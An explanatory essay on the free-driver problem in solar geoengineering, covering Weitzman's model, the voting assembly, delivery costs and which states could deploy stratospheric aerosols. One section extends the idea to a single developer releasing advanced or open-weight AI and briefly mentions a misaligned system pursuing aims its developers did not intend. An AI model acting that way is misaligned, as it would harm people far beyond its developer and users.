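# The free-driver problem: from solar geoengineering to unilateral deployment of advanced AI

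## What is the free-driver problem, and how does it differ from free-riding?

A free-driver problem arises when one actor can change something everyone shares, at little or no net loss to itself. Whoever wants the largest change then sets the level for everyone, and that level is usually too high. Economists developed the idea for solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The name plays on free-riding, in which people leave others to pay for something that benefits everyone, so too little of it is provided. Some of the same features appear when a single company or state builds or releases a powerful AI system.

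### Externalities, public goods and free-riding

Both problems begin with externalities, which are effects of one actor's choice on others that the actor does not pay for or get paid for. Carbon dioxide emissions are the standard example. *Playing God*, a 2012 *Foreign Policy* article by the economists Wagner and Weitzman, puts the damage from each ton at $20 or more. A return flight across the United States emits about a ton per passenger, but airlines do not add the $20 to the fare.

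Some externalities affect everyone. A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and its provider usually cannot exclude anyone from using it. *Why Cooperate?* (Whiteside, 2009), a review of a book on global public goods, gives the textbook example of a lighthouse, which helps every passing ship. A public bad, such as polluted air, also affects everyone, but people want to avoid it and cannot.

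A stable climate is a public good, which countries help provide by cutting emissions. Suppose a cut costs a country $10 billion and prevents $50 billion of damage worldwide, $2 billion of it inside that country. The world gains $40 billion overall, but the country loses $8 billion. Other governments face much the same calculation, so each does best by leaving the cuts to others, which is free-riding. It can prevent cuts even when their benefits far exceed their cost. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) puts the damage from climate change at around $10 trillion a year and the cost of dealing with it at around $1 trillion. Countries' record on emissions is consistent with free-riding. Barrett (2007), in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering*, wrote that stabilising the atmosphere would take a worldwide cut of 60 to 80% in carbon dioxide emissions. At the time, emissions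 had risen by about 20% since countries adopted the United Nations climate convention.

### Stratospheric aerosol injection

Solar geoengineering reduces the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, without removing greenhouse gases. In its leading form, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), aircraft would release reflective particles, or a gas such as sulphur dioxide that turns into them, in the stratosphere, which begins about 8 km up at high latitudes and 20 km up in the tropics. The best evidence that this would work comes from volcanic eruptions. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, it put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet cooled by roughly 0.5 °C over the following year or two. Most economists use that figure, which is at the top of the likely range. The Royal Society's policy briefing *Solar radiation modification* (2025) gives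 a peak cooling of 0.3 to 0.5 °C.

The particles drop out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so the cooling lasts only while somebody keeps replacing them. But according to the Royal Society, a fifth of any pulse of carbon dioxide is still in the air after 1,000 years. SAI would do nothing to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic as they absorb carbon dioxide, and its effects on rainfall would depend on who did it and how. Climate models suggest that spraying only near the equator or in only one hemisphere, as a country acting for itself might well do, could greatly change rainfall patterns across the tropics.

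Because the particles are short-lived and the gas is long-lived, suddenly stopping large-scale SAI would cause rapid warming, known as termination shock. In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, Parker and Irvine (2018) found that for this to happen, the cooling would have to be large (more than a few tenths of a degree), end abruptly, and stay off. Only about half of the temperature response to a sudden change arrives within ten years, so even an overnight halt to 0.4 °C of cooling would add about 0.2 °C in the first decade. The amount of particles would also take more than eight months to fall by half, so operators would have some months to restart before temperatures rose much.

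Parker and Irvine conclude that spare aircraft and an agreement among a few powerful countries would protect the system against all but the most extreme catastrophes, and that earlier writers had overrated the risk. Their case depends on somebody being able and willing to restart deployment. It is also politically awkward, because once a large deployment has run for decades, every country has a stake in keeping it going, including those that never wanted it.

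### From cheap cooling to the free driver

The economist Schelling (1996) recognised early, in *The economic diplomacy of geoengineering*, that the politics of geoengineering would differ from those of emission cuts. Cutting emissions requires governments to change the behaviour of whole populations through regulations and incentives. Putting something in the stratosphere requires neither that nor the participation of every country. States would have to decide what to do, how much of it to do, and who pays. Schelling thought this might make greenhouse policy immensely simpler, because sharing costs is a familiar problem for governments.

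Barrett started from the same low cost but was more worried. Let C be the cost of geoengineering and B₁ the benefit to the country that gains most from it. If B₁ is greater than C, universal inaction cannot be a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone, because that country would gain by going ahead. A different country may be the one that acts, since any country whose own benefit exceeds C would do so if all the others held off. If C exceeds every country's own benefit, a coalition can still act when its members' combined benefits exceed C, but doing nothing is then also an equilibrium.

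So for Barrett the hard part is settling who gets to decide. He cites estimates that Russia, China and Canada might gain from moderate warming, which would give them reason to object to a cooler planet. He looked for guidance in two cases where a few countries controlled a risk to all the others. The European states behind the Large Hadron Collider and four partner countries went ahead without asking anyone else, despite speculation that there was a very small chance its collisions would destroy the Earth. In the other case, the United States and Russia held the last known stocks of smallpox virus. The World Health Organization polled its 190 members in 1998, and its assembly later reached a compromise by acclamation. Barrett preferred the smallpox process but thought geoengineering looked more like the collider, because no institution set rules for what countries could do. The contrast is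 weaker than he suggests, since 74 of the countries that answered the poll wanted the virus destroyed and the two holders kept it anyway.

The name "free driver" comes from Wagner and Weitzman. They wrote that anyone able to fly a fleet of planes at high altitude could try to alter the climate, and that it would be cheap "from the narrow perspective of those doing the geoengineering", which explains the "free". They described free-riding and free-driving as opposite extremes and said the diplomatic task was to coordinate inaction.

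Barrett's inequality determines whether somebody acts, but not how much cooling they choose. Weitzman (2015) addressed that second question in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*. He coined the word "gob" for something shared by all that is good for some people and bad for others, depending on how much of it there is. A free-driver externality is a gob that can be produced at zero or negligible cost. In his formal model, the country that wants the most sets the amount, and every country that wanted less has to live with the excess.

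| | Free-riding (emission cuts) | Free-driving (solar geoengineering) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the outcome | All countries, each by a little | The country that wants the most |
| Usual failure | Too little | Too much |
| What an agreement must achieve | Get many countries to pay | Get the few that could act alone to hold back, and settle how much is allowed |

Weitzman thought free-driving might be easier to resolve than free-riding, since there is no large bill to divide among unwilling payers. That advantage shrinks when the country eager to act believes it is in danger. Wagner and Weitzman had pointed to Bangladesh, whose finance minister would have to weigh cloud-brightening, another way of reflecting sunlight, against the cost of moving tens of millions of people. A government in that position gives up a great deal by holding back, even if it has no bill to pay. The two problems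 also reinforce each other, because the longer countries free-ride on emission cuts, the hotter it gets and the stronger the temptation to free-drive.

### How separate efforts add up

Whether a shared good is undersupplied depends partly on how individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules. Under summation, the ordinary case, every contribution counts, as with emission cuts. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest effort sets the level for everyone, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest effort matters. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, sorts global public goods similarly, into aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. He treats "mutual restraint", or agreeing what states ought not to do, as a separate subject.

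Solar geoengineering resembles a best-shot public good in that one country's effort determines the result, but this category does not fully describe it. Hirshleifer showed that the best-shot rule makes under-provision of an ordinary public good worse. If a single interceptor could protect the whole Earth from an asteroid, for example, each country able to build one would rather that another did. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed the prediction in experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, finding the most free-riding under best-shot and the least under weakest-link.

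One actor's ability to supply something alone does not by itself lead to too much of it. Low cost removes most of the reason to wait for somebody else, but oversupply also requires disagreement about how much is wanted. A better asteroid interceptor harms nobody, whereas each extra bit of cooling that the keenest country adds takes the others further past the temperature they would have chosen.

Particles from different countries add up, just as emissions do, so the physics of SAI does not follow a best-shot rule. Suppose three countries want 1, 2 and 5 units of cooling. If the first two supply one unit each, the third adds three more and the total is 5. If the first two supply nothing, the third supplies all 5. In both cases the total equals the largest amount any country wants, because countries can add cooling but cannot remove it.

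The result depends heavily on that last assumption. *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2018) examines what happens if countries acquire counter-geoengineering, the technical means to cancel another actor's solar geoengineering. Weitzman had considered the two extremes. If others could reverse the cooling for free, there would be no settled outcome, only what he called anarchy. If they could not reverse it, the actor with the most extreme preference would determine the outcome. He assumed the second case in his model because he judged counter-geoengineering to be difficult.

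### Five conditions

Weitzman does not set out his requirements as a list, but a free-driver problem in its pure form needs five things to be true.

1. One actor suffices. It can bring about the whole effect without partners. An actor that needs partners has to bargain with them, and the more cautious ones can hold it back.
2. Its net cost is small. What the actor spends, along with any penalty that others impose, is minor beside what it gains. When the cost is high, everyone waits for someone else and free-riding returns.
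3. Nobody can opt out of the effects. If each country could set its own temperature, a neighbour's choice would be no concern of its own.
4. Actors disagree on how much is best. If they all wanted the same amount, the one that supplied it would be doing the others a favour.
5. Others cannot easily undo it. Where they can, the likely result is a tug-of-war.

Real cases meet these conditions to varying degrees. SAI meets them only approximately, because it would cost money and other countries could resist it.

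### Why one AI developer's choice could affect everyone

Advanced AI here means AI that is at or beyond the level of the strongest systems of the day and can affect people far outside the organisation that runs it. A single company can decide to train such a system and when to release it. If the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, the harm could reach people beyond the company and its customers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. People in countries with no say over the developer would live with the results of such "open weights", whether those are cheap medical advice or a new means of attack.

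Economists do not appear to have applied Weitzman's model to AI, so any comparison has to take the model's conditions one at a time. The condition that acting is cheap looks doubtful, at least for developers, because training a leading system is very expensive, although downloading a published one costs almost nothing.

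## Why does the most eager actor decide for everyone, and what would be best?

Weitzman circulated his model of free-driving in December 2012 and published a revised version in 2015. The model uses little more than arithmetic. Each country has a preferred amount of cooling and loses something for every unit above or below it. From this, Weitzman works out how much cooling results if each country acts alone and how much would be best for the world. He then finds a voting rule that would produce the best amount.

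### Too much and too little

One more unit of a gob, such as solar geoengineering, can be good or bad depending on the country and how much there already is. A hot country might welcome the first three units of cooling but dislike the fourth, while a cold country might dislike the first.

Suppose the world consists of five countries with equal populations, which prefer 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 units of solar geoengineering. A unit could be some yearly tonnage of sulphur dioxide. Write xᵢ for the level that country i prefers and y for the actual level. The loss to each citizen of country i is then

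- λ(y − xᵢ) if y is above xᵢ, so that there is too much
- (1 − λ)(xᵢ − y) if y is below xᵢ, so that there is too little.

The weight λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. The higher it is, the worse a unit too many is compared with a unit too few. Weitzman compares this to a criminal trial, where most people think convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. He thinks too much geoengineering is likewise worse than too little because it is riskier, though he allows that some scenarios would reverse this. He sets λ at 3/4, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. A country then loses 0.75 for each unit too many and 0.25 for each unit too few.

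### When countries act alone

Cooling in the model costs nothing to produce. Any country can add to it, and no country can remove what another has added. Suppose the total is 1 unit. The countries that want 0 and 0.5 already have more than they want but can't reduce it. The countries that want 2 and 4 both gain by adding more. Once the total reaches 2, only the country that wants 4 still gains by adding, and it continues until the total reaches 4. No country can then do better by changing only its own choice, so 4 is the Nash equilibrium.

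The equilibrium is the highest level that any country prefers, however many countries there are. Weitzman calls the country with that preference the dominant free driver. It has no more power than the others in any ordinary sense, since all of them have the same free technology. It gets its way because countries can only raise the level, and the others have no reason to raise it further once it is higher than they want.

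This is why the result depends on other countries being unable to reverse the cooling. If countries could remove cooling as freely as they add it, at least four of the five would want to change any given total and could do so. "Irreversible" here means only that other countries can't undo the cooling, since the free driver can stop whenever it likes. If reversal is possible but expensive, the outcome depends on how much each side will spend on counter-geoengineering.

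With λ at 3/4, the five countries' losses at three different levels are as follows.

| Level the country prefers | Loss at 0 | Loss at 0.5 | Loss at 4 (free driver's choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 2.625 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.35 | 1.875 |

Four out of five countries are worse off with 4 units of geoengineering than with none. Even the second most eager country, which wants 2 units, would rather have none than 4.

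People with these incentives behave roughly as the model predicts. *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a laboratory game with groups of six players, each a team of two people. The instructions never mentioned the climate. In every group, two players did best if the group supplied 2 units in total, two if it supplied 6, and two if it supplied 10. Each player started a round with 150 units of experimental money, paid 4 for every unit it supplied, and lost 10 for every unit the group's total was above or below that player's target.

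There were only six groups, but their average total of 9.8 was close to the predicted 10. The two most eager players supplied 86% of it. Because too much and too little reduced earnings equally in this game, the best total was the middle preference, 6, and the groups earned 82% of what they would have earned at that total. The result is evidence about how people respond to such payoffs, but a laboratory experiment can't establish whether governments face similar ones.

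The players in that experiment paid for each unit, and the five-country example can include a price too. A country below its preferred level gains 0.25 from each unit it adds. If a unit costs its supplier less than 0.25, the keenest country raises the level to 4, and if it costs more, nobody supplies any. A fall in the price from 0.26 to 0.24 would therefore raise the average loss from 0.375 to 1.875, not counting the free driver's spending. Cheaper technology can thus leave the world worse off, and Heyen and Tavoni (2025), in *Public GoBs*, found the same in a more general model when countries' preferences are far apart. They also found that once a gob costs something to provide, free-riding and free-driving both distort how much of it countries supply.

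### The level that would be best

Weitzman compares outcomes for the world as a whole by adding up everyone's losses, as a utilitarian would. The best level is the one with the smallest total loss or, equivalently, the smallest average loss.

Consider a small rise from some level y. Let F(y) be the share of the world's people who want y or less. The rise takes them further from what they want and costs them λ per unit. Everyone else, a share of 1 − F(y), still wants more and gains 1 − λ per unit. For each unit of the rise, the average loss therefore changes by

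λF(y) − (1 − λ)(1 − F(y)) = F(y) + λ − 1.

As long as F(y) is less than 1 − λ, this number is negative and more cooling helps. The best level is where the share of people who want no more cooling reaches 1 − λ, which is a quarter when λ is 3/4.

In the example, the best level is 0.5, the lowest level at which at least a quarter of people want no more. That share is 20% at level 0 and 40% at 0.5. The average loss falls steadily from 0.375 at level 0 to 0.35 at 0.5, then rises at an increasing rate, to 0.425 at level 1, 0.775 at 2 and 1.875 at 4.

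The free driver's choice is thus five times as bad as doing nothing, while the best level is only slightly better. Nearly all the benefit of international control in this example comes from stopping the free driver rather than from fine-tuning the level afterwards. The best level also doesn't depend on exactly how much the most eager country wants. If it wanted 40 units instead of 4, the free-driving outcome would be 40 and the best level would still be 0.5.

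The best level changes in steps as λ changes, because there are only five countries. Losses in the next table can be compared only within a row, because λ also affects their scale.

| λ | Cost of a unit too many relative to a unit too few | Best level | Average loss at best level | Average loss at 0 | Average loss at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | one third | 2 | 0.525 | 1.125 | 0.625 |
| 1/2 | equal | 1 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
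| 2/3 | 2 times | 0.5 | 0.433 | 0.5 | 1.667 |
| 3/4 | 3 times | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 1.875 |
| 4/5 | 4 times | anything from 0 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 9/10 | 9 times | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2.25 |

The free driver's 4 units are the best level only if λ is 1/5 or less, meaning that a unit too few does at least four times as much harm as a unit too many.

But Weitzman notes in a footnote that the world might be better off with the free driver's level than with none, even if that level is far from the best. Under his loss function, the free driver's level beats zero when the average preferred level is more than λ times the highest one. The five countries want 1.5 units on average, well below λ times the highest, which is 3, so in this example zero would be better.

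If the world gets hotter, the same countries might want 2, 3, 3.5, 3.5 and 4 units. The average is 3.2, which passes the test. The average loss is 0.6 at the free driver's level, 0.8 at zero and 0.25 at the best level, 3 units. The harm a free driver does therefore depends on how far the level it wants is from what everyone else wants. A country that wants only slightly more cooling than the rest could do less harm by going ahead than a permanent ban on geoengineering would.

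### Why a supermajority vote finds the best level

Calculating the best level directly would require knowing what every country wants. Weitzman's main result is that countries can find it by voting instead. Under his rule, raising the level requires a supermajority, a share of at least θ (theta) of the votes, where θ is more than half. Lowering it takes only 1 − θ. He proves that if θ equals λ, a level has the smallest total loss exactly when no proposal to raise or lower it can defeat it.

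This follows from the formula for a small rise. The average loss falls if F(y) is less than 1 − λ, that is, if more than a share λ of people want more. A vote on the rise counts exactly those people. Nobody has to measure or add up losses, because the threshold already includes the judgement that too much is worse than too little.

In the five-country world, each country has 20% of the votes. With λ at 3/4, raising the level takes 75% of the votes and lowering it takes 25%. If the level starts at zero, it rises to 0.5, because the four countries that prefer 0.5 to 0 have 80% of the votes. It then stays there, because only three countries (60%) support a further rise to 1 and only one (20%) wants to return to zero.

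If the free driver has already set the level at 4, the other four countries can also vote to cut it straight to 0.5. If λ is 4/5 and the thresholds are 80% and 20%, votes can move the level back and forth between 0 and 0.5 indefinitely, since both proposals just reach their threshold. This does no damage in the model, because the two levels are equally good.

With θ and λ both at one half, the theorem becomes the median voter theorem, in which simple majority voting settles on whatever the middle voter wants. A higher threshold gives control to a country lower in the ranking. Under free-driving the country at the top decides, and under a three-quarters rule the country a quarter of the way up from the bottom does. Economists call this type of rule a positional dictator, and nobody can gain by exaggerating under it. The country that wants 4 units could claim to want 40, but it would be voting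 for the same increases.

### The proposed assembly

Weitzman used the theorem to propose a permanent international body. Its central part would be a general assembly in which each country's votes are proportional to, say, its population. Raising the level of geoengineering would require three quarters of the votes, and lowering it would require one quarter. An executive arm would carry out the decisions and penalise countries that disobeyed them, and a judicial arm would settle disputes.

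Weitzman (2018), in *Thinking about SG*, a brief for a conference on solar geoengineering, named this body the World Climate Assembly and gave the intuitive case for its lopsided rule. He argued that increasing geoengineering should need more votes than reducing it, because an increase moves the world away from familiar conditions towards unknown and riskier ones. The threshold can vary with how cautious people are. It should be two thirds if too much geoengineering is twice as bad as too little, and four fifths if it is four times as bad. By the same logic, requiring unanimity would make sense only if too little geoengineering did negligible harm.

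He thought countries should ideally settle the threshold at a constitutional convention well before free-driving became a real threat, while they were still unsure which side of later votes they would be on.

Voting by population would give a few countries a great deal of power. India and China each have a little over a sixth of the world's people, so together they could block any increase or force a cut, though neither could alone. Letting a quarter of the votes force a cut also looks less safe once a large deployment has been running for decades, because a rapid cut could cause termination shock. The model leaves out this risk because its losses depend only on the current level, not on how fast it changes. A real assembly would need some limit on how quickly a minority could bring the level down.

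Although this kind of agreement involves no large bill to divide, Weitzman claimed only that it might be "ever-so-slightly easier" to reach than one on emissions, and he admitted that the argument was informal. He also knew of no comparable proof for any voting rule in a free-rider problem.

### What the proof leaves out

The theorem requires every country to have the same λ. Countries can want different levels, but a shortfall of one unit must harm each of them equally. Weitzman called this a very strong assumption and said he could not give it a strong foundation, but he kept it because it produces a sharp result.

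A vote reflects how many people want more but not how badly they need it, which is harmless only when the need is about equal. This matters most in the case people worry about, where a country turns to geoengineering because it is desperate. Suppose that for the country that wants 4 units, each unit too few causes a loss of 2.5 instead of 0.25, perhaps because its coastal cities are flooding. The best level for the world is now 2, but the assembly still settles on 0.5 because the desperate country has the same 20% of the votes as before. The average loss at 0.5 is 1.925, slightly more than the 1.875 under free-driving, so the vote gives a worse result than having no rule at all.

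*Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) criticises the model for leaving out sanctions and counter-geoengineering. This criticism is fair to the equilibrium, which includes neither, but slightly unfair to the paper as a whole. Weitzman considered reversal but set it aside as too difficult, and his assembly would have the power to impose penalties. He did not explain who would enforce them against a country able to ignore the assembly.

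He also did not explain why countries would join, and answered that question only by asking what the alternatives were. Finus and Furini (2022) object that he does not show how countries would agree on the voting rule, or what they could do about those that refuse to follow the majority. He had conceded much of this himself, calling his proposal naive and saying that there were very few precedents for binding international votes.

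In the five-country world, the country that wants 4 units loses nothing under free-driving and 0.875 under the vote, so it has no incentive to join the assembly. If it stays out, the level will still be 4 however the other four vote. That makes it the only country whose membership is essential, even though joining would make it worse off.

The other countries could pay the free driver to hold back. Moving from 4 units to 0.5 saves the other four countries 8.5 between them, nearly ten times what the free driver gives up. Heyen and Tavoni (2024), in *Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering*, a review of the economics, report that Bakalova and Belaia (2023) reached a similar conclusion in a fuller model, where the others gained enough from restraint to buy off the free drivers. But payments bring back the argument over who pays, which Weitzman's rule was meant to avoid. When Ghidoni, Abatayo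 and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, let players in a laboratory experiment offer each other money for restraint, efficiency improved only modestly. Many offers were not worth accepting, and players also rejected some worthwhile ones.

The most encouraging result on joining an agreement comes from *Agreeing on public goods or bads* (Ansink and Weikard, 2025). In its model, an agreement that includes every country is stable unless the countries want almost exactly the same thing, so disagreement makes cooperation easier. But these countries can pay one another and can push the level down as well as up, and they join mainly to avoid spending money to counteract one another. Weitzman's free driver lacks that reason to join, because nobody in his model can push the level back down.

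## Could one country really cool the planet alone?

In Weitzman's model, the free driver can cool the planet at no cost, and nobody can stop it. A real free driver would have to pay for the program, but that would be easier than getting the aircraft it needs, which no company has built yet, or flying them for decades while other governments objected.

### What delivery costs

To cool the whole planet efficiently, aircraft would release particles over the tropics and subtropics at about 20 km. No existing aircraft can carry a useful load that high and stay there. McClellan, Keith and Apt made the first comprehensive estimate of delivery costs in 2012. They considered modified business jets, but the manufacturers say these can't fly above about 16 km. Fighters have reached 18 km, but only briefly. Balloons and large naval guns could deliver the particles, but they would cost more than ten times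 as much per tonne as a purpose-built plane.

SAIL (short for SAI Lofter) is a 2018 design for such a plane. It would weigh about as much as a large single-aisle airliner but have twice the wing area and four engines instead of two. It would carry 25 tonnes of molten sulphur and burn it on board to make sulphur dioxide. The design comes with a deployment programme that starts modestly. Flights begin in 2033 and offset half of any further growth in the warming effect of greenhouse gases. Eight aircraft make about 4,000 flights in the first year and cool the planet by 0.02 °C. By the fifteenth year, 95 aircraft make 60,000 flights and the cooling reaches 0.3 °C.

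The programme would cost about $3.6 billion before the first operational flight. The amount included for developing the airframe is little more than a guess. The designers took a high estimate of $1 billion and doubled it because aircraft projects usually overrun. Students at Delft University of Technology estimated that developing a comparable aircraft would cost $14 billion. Over 15 years, though, doubling the development cost would raise the cost per tonne by only 7%. The amount of cooling each tonne produces is a more important unknown. If it is half what the designers assumed, the 15-year total rises from $36 billion to $68.5 billion.

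Later estimates cover larger programmes. Wake Smith, of the Yale School of the Environment, calculated the cost per degree in *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020). ECGI's blog post *Cooling the planet on credit*, about Hartzmark and Shue's paper, and SRM360's general-audience article *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* each give a round figure for a programme at scale.

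| Estimate | What it assumes | Delivery cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| McClellan, Keith and Apt, 2012 | A new aircraft type that delivers 1 million tonnes a year | About $1.5 billion |
| SAIL design, 2018 | Cooling that grows from 0.02 °C to 0.3 °C over 15 years | $2.25 billion on average |
| *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* | Each 1 °C of warming avoided | About $18 billion |
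| ECGI | Substantial cooling of the planet | $10–20 billion |
| SRM360 | Enough cooling to slow or halt global warming | Tens of billions |

The cost estimates differ mostly because they are for different amounts of cooling. In its fifteenth year, the SAIL programme would cost about $4.1 billion for 0.3 °C of cooling, or roughly $14 billion per degree, which is not far from Smith's $18 billion.

How many countries could afford solar geoengineering therefore depends on how much cooling they want. When SAIL's designers made their calculations, around 50 countries had military budgets above $3 billion a year, so dozens of governments could pay for the small programme. Smith concluded that individuals, small states and other potential rogue actors could not afford substantial cooling, which left only large national economies and coalitions that include at least one such economy.

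All these figures also depend on the assumption that the engineering works. *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies* warns that supply-chain and governance problems could rule out many of the options that look good in models. It raises the strongest doubts about solid particles, which are less well understood than sulphur, are hard to disperse at the right size and may clump together.

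### Costs beyond delivery

An operator would also want to monitor what its particles were doing. The entire budget of the US government's climate research programme, about $3 billion a year, is a rough guide to what that would cost. Adding it to the average cost of the SAIL programme would more than double the total, to $5.25 billion a year, which is still cheap for a large economy.

An economist asking whether the world should do this has to include damage to other countries, such as rain moving away from a neighbour's farms. But someone predicting whether a country would go ahead should mostly leave that damage out, unless the operator would have to pay compensation.

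The operator does face political consequences. It might lose trade or allies, or have to defend its bases. In the five-country example, a trade embargo would add to the keenest country's price per unit just as jet fuel does, and a high enough price would stop that country from deploying. These consequences are much harder to estimate than the price of an aircraft, since they depend on who objects and how strongly. A country that spends $18 billion a year on flights could lose far more than that if a major trading partner closed its market.

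### Ten countries could build the fleet

In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) asked which actors could carry out a large programme of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) without much help and against substantial opposition. Their test case is 1 °C of cooling by 2050, compared with a world without SAI. Flights would have to run continuously over the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres. The planet would cool by about 0.5 °C a decade, more than twice as fast as it is now warming. They chose this case because some influential commentators have contemplated something similar and because it is at the outer limit of what seems politically realistic, though they don't think anyone should do it.

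The programme would need from just under a hundred to several hundred aircraft to put between 1 and 10 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere each year. Only a few companies, such as Boeing, Airbus and Rolls-Royce, could design and build the airframes or the engines. These companies depend so heavily on their home governments that, according to the paper, they wouldn't work on a project their governments opposed. Ten countries are left: the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, India and Brazil.

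The same reasoning rules out a "greenfinger", a very rich person who decides to cool the planet alone. Horton and colleagues say the largest corporations and wealthiest individuals might be able to afford the programme, citing Smith's 2020 cost estimate, although Smith had concluded that individuals could not. This inconsistency barely weakens their argument, because a billionaire with enough money would still need a company to build the planes, and that company would still answer to its government.

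The list of ten looks generous, however. The paper defines technical capability as being able to deliver the particles without help from others. By its own account of the industry, only the United States, China, Russia, France and Germany have both a leading airframe maker and a leading engine maker. The United Kingdom and Japan are listed only for engines, and Canada, India and Brazil only for airframes. The other five would have to learn to make the missing half or buy it abroad, where a supplier's government could block the sale.

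Bases are less of an obstacle. Six of the ten already have access to airfields at suitable latitudes in both hemispheres, although Russia's access depends on its position in Syria and Africa. India may be close enough to the equator to operate from its own territory. Germany, Japan and Canada have no such access today but might be able to negotiate it.

### Two could keep it flying

A country with a fleet of aircraft could start the flights, but the cooling would last only as long as the flights continued. Horton called unilateral geoengineering a myth in 2011. Parson argued in 2014 that a country acting alone would need more than money, technology and aircraft. It would also need territory, global standing, and enough military strength to deter others from stopping the flights by force.

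Horton and colleagues argue that only the United States and China are powerful enough to carry on against strong opposition, and that the same power would let them stop any of the other eight. Their main evidence is the gap between these two countries and the rest. In 2023, adjusted for price differences, China's economy was worth about $33 trillion, the American economy about $27 trillion, and India's, the third largest, about $13 trillion. Military spending supports the claim less well. China spent about $269 billion, which is closer to Russia's $109 billion than to the United States' $916 billion.

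India is their example of a country that could build the fleet but not keep it in the air, because either superpower could stop the flights without shooting down a plane. India's drug industry depends on ingredients from China, which could cut off the supply with little harm to itself. India's armed forces rely on Russian equipment and spare parts, and Russia increasingly relies on China. India's digital networks are also vulnerable to cyberattack.

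If the United States and China both supported a programme, nobody else could stop it, and if both opposed one, it would probably not happen. If they disagreed, Horton and colleagues think nobody can know in advance which would prevail, and they worry that the dispute could contribute to a war. As of 2025, neither government had an official position on solar geoengineering. If neither turned out to care much, the other eight would have more freedom to act.

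The paper checks this reasoning against three Cold War disputes over things that countries share. In Antarctica, both superpowers wanted scientific research to continue. Argentina, Australia and Chile feared for their territorial claims, but they gave way under American pressure, and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set the claims aside. The superpowers disagreed in the second case, Project West Ford, a US Air Force experiment to put a belt of hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The Soviet Union threatened to destroy the belt by sending needles around the planet in the opposite direction. The United States went ahead anyway in 1963, and the Soviet government sent a letter of complaint to the United Nations.

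The third case, nuclear testing in the atmosphere, matters most, because here both superpowers wanted everyone else to stop. They and the United Kingdom agreed in 1963 to end their own atmospheric tests, but France and China refused to join the treaty. In 1974 France announced that it would move its tests underground, and China did so in 1980. Horton and colleagues count this as a success for superpower opposition, but it took 11 years with France and 17 with China. The United States also secretly helped France to test underground, and may have helped China too.

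If a country could defy both superpowers for that long with SAI, it could cool the planet by 0.5 to 0.9 °C at the rate in the 2050 scenario. By then its opponents would also have a reason to hesitate, because forcing it to stop abruptly could cause termination shock. But SAI is easier to disrupt than a nuclear test, which is a single event at a site the country controls. SAI needs many flights every day from airfields that may be on foreign soil. The nuclear case still suggests that a determined middle-sized power could hold out for years, so it is less certain that only two countries could persist than that few could.

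### Could a country do it secretly?

A country that couldn't withstand opposition might try to avoid it by acting in secret. *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs* (Smith, Alberola and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways civilians could detect such a programme. Satellites that already monitor sulphur pollution from individual sources could pick up the plumes shortly after release, and observers could spot the aircraft. Either method would reveal a programme long before it was large enough to affect another country's climate. Small experiments, with negligible effects at the surface, could easily stay secret.

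The SAIL figures make this plausible. In the first year, 4,000 flights by airliner-sized planes would cool the planet by only 0.02 °C, far less than its temperature normally varies from one year to the next. Operating from a single remote island near the equator would attract less attention, but the planes would have to fly up to 2,000 miles north and south to reach the best latitudes, which would roughly double both the size of the fleet and the cost. An operator that used something other than sulphur might avoid detection by satellite, but it would still have to hide the planes.

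Detection gives other governments time to object, but that helps only if they have some means of making the operator listen. Wake Smith is an author of the 2020 cost estimate, the ten-country analysis and the detection study, so although the three support one another, they are not independent checks.

### Smaller programmes

Some economists still think a single country could act alone. Hartzmark and Shue argue that the low cost makes this feasible, and that a country suffering severe heat may have both the means and the motive. They add that it might not need to carry out a threat to deploy, because other countries could organise a joint deployment first to avoid having one imposed on them.

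This would give a vulnerable country considerable influence even if it could not run a programme for decades, but only if others believed it could start one. Few of the countries most threatened by heat could build the planes. India is the obvious exception, but it has a great deal to lose from a confrontation with China or the United States.

Starting a deployment is much easier than completing one. Horton and colleagues concede that their conclusion covers only the large, fast programme, and that the ability to start might matter most. They describe a smaller deployment that would measurably change the stratosphere worldwide but let its operator claim it was doing no significant harm to other countries, the threshold in international law. Any of the ten could do this, and the superpowers might not think it worth a fight. Once flights had begun, other governments' positions could shift in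 either direction. If each small increase seemed too minor to oppose, a country could gradually reach a level that nobody would have accepted at the start.

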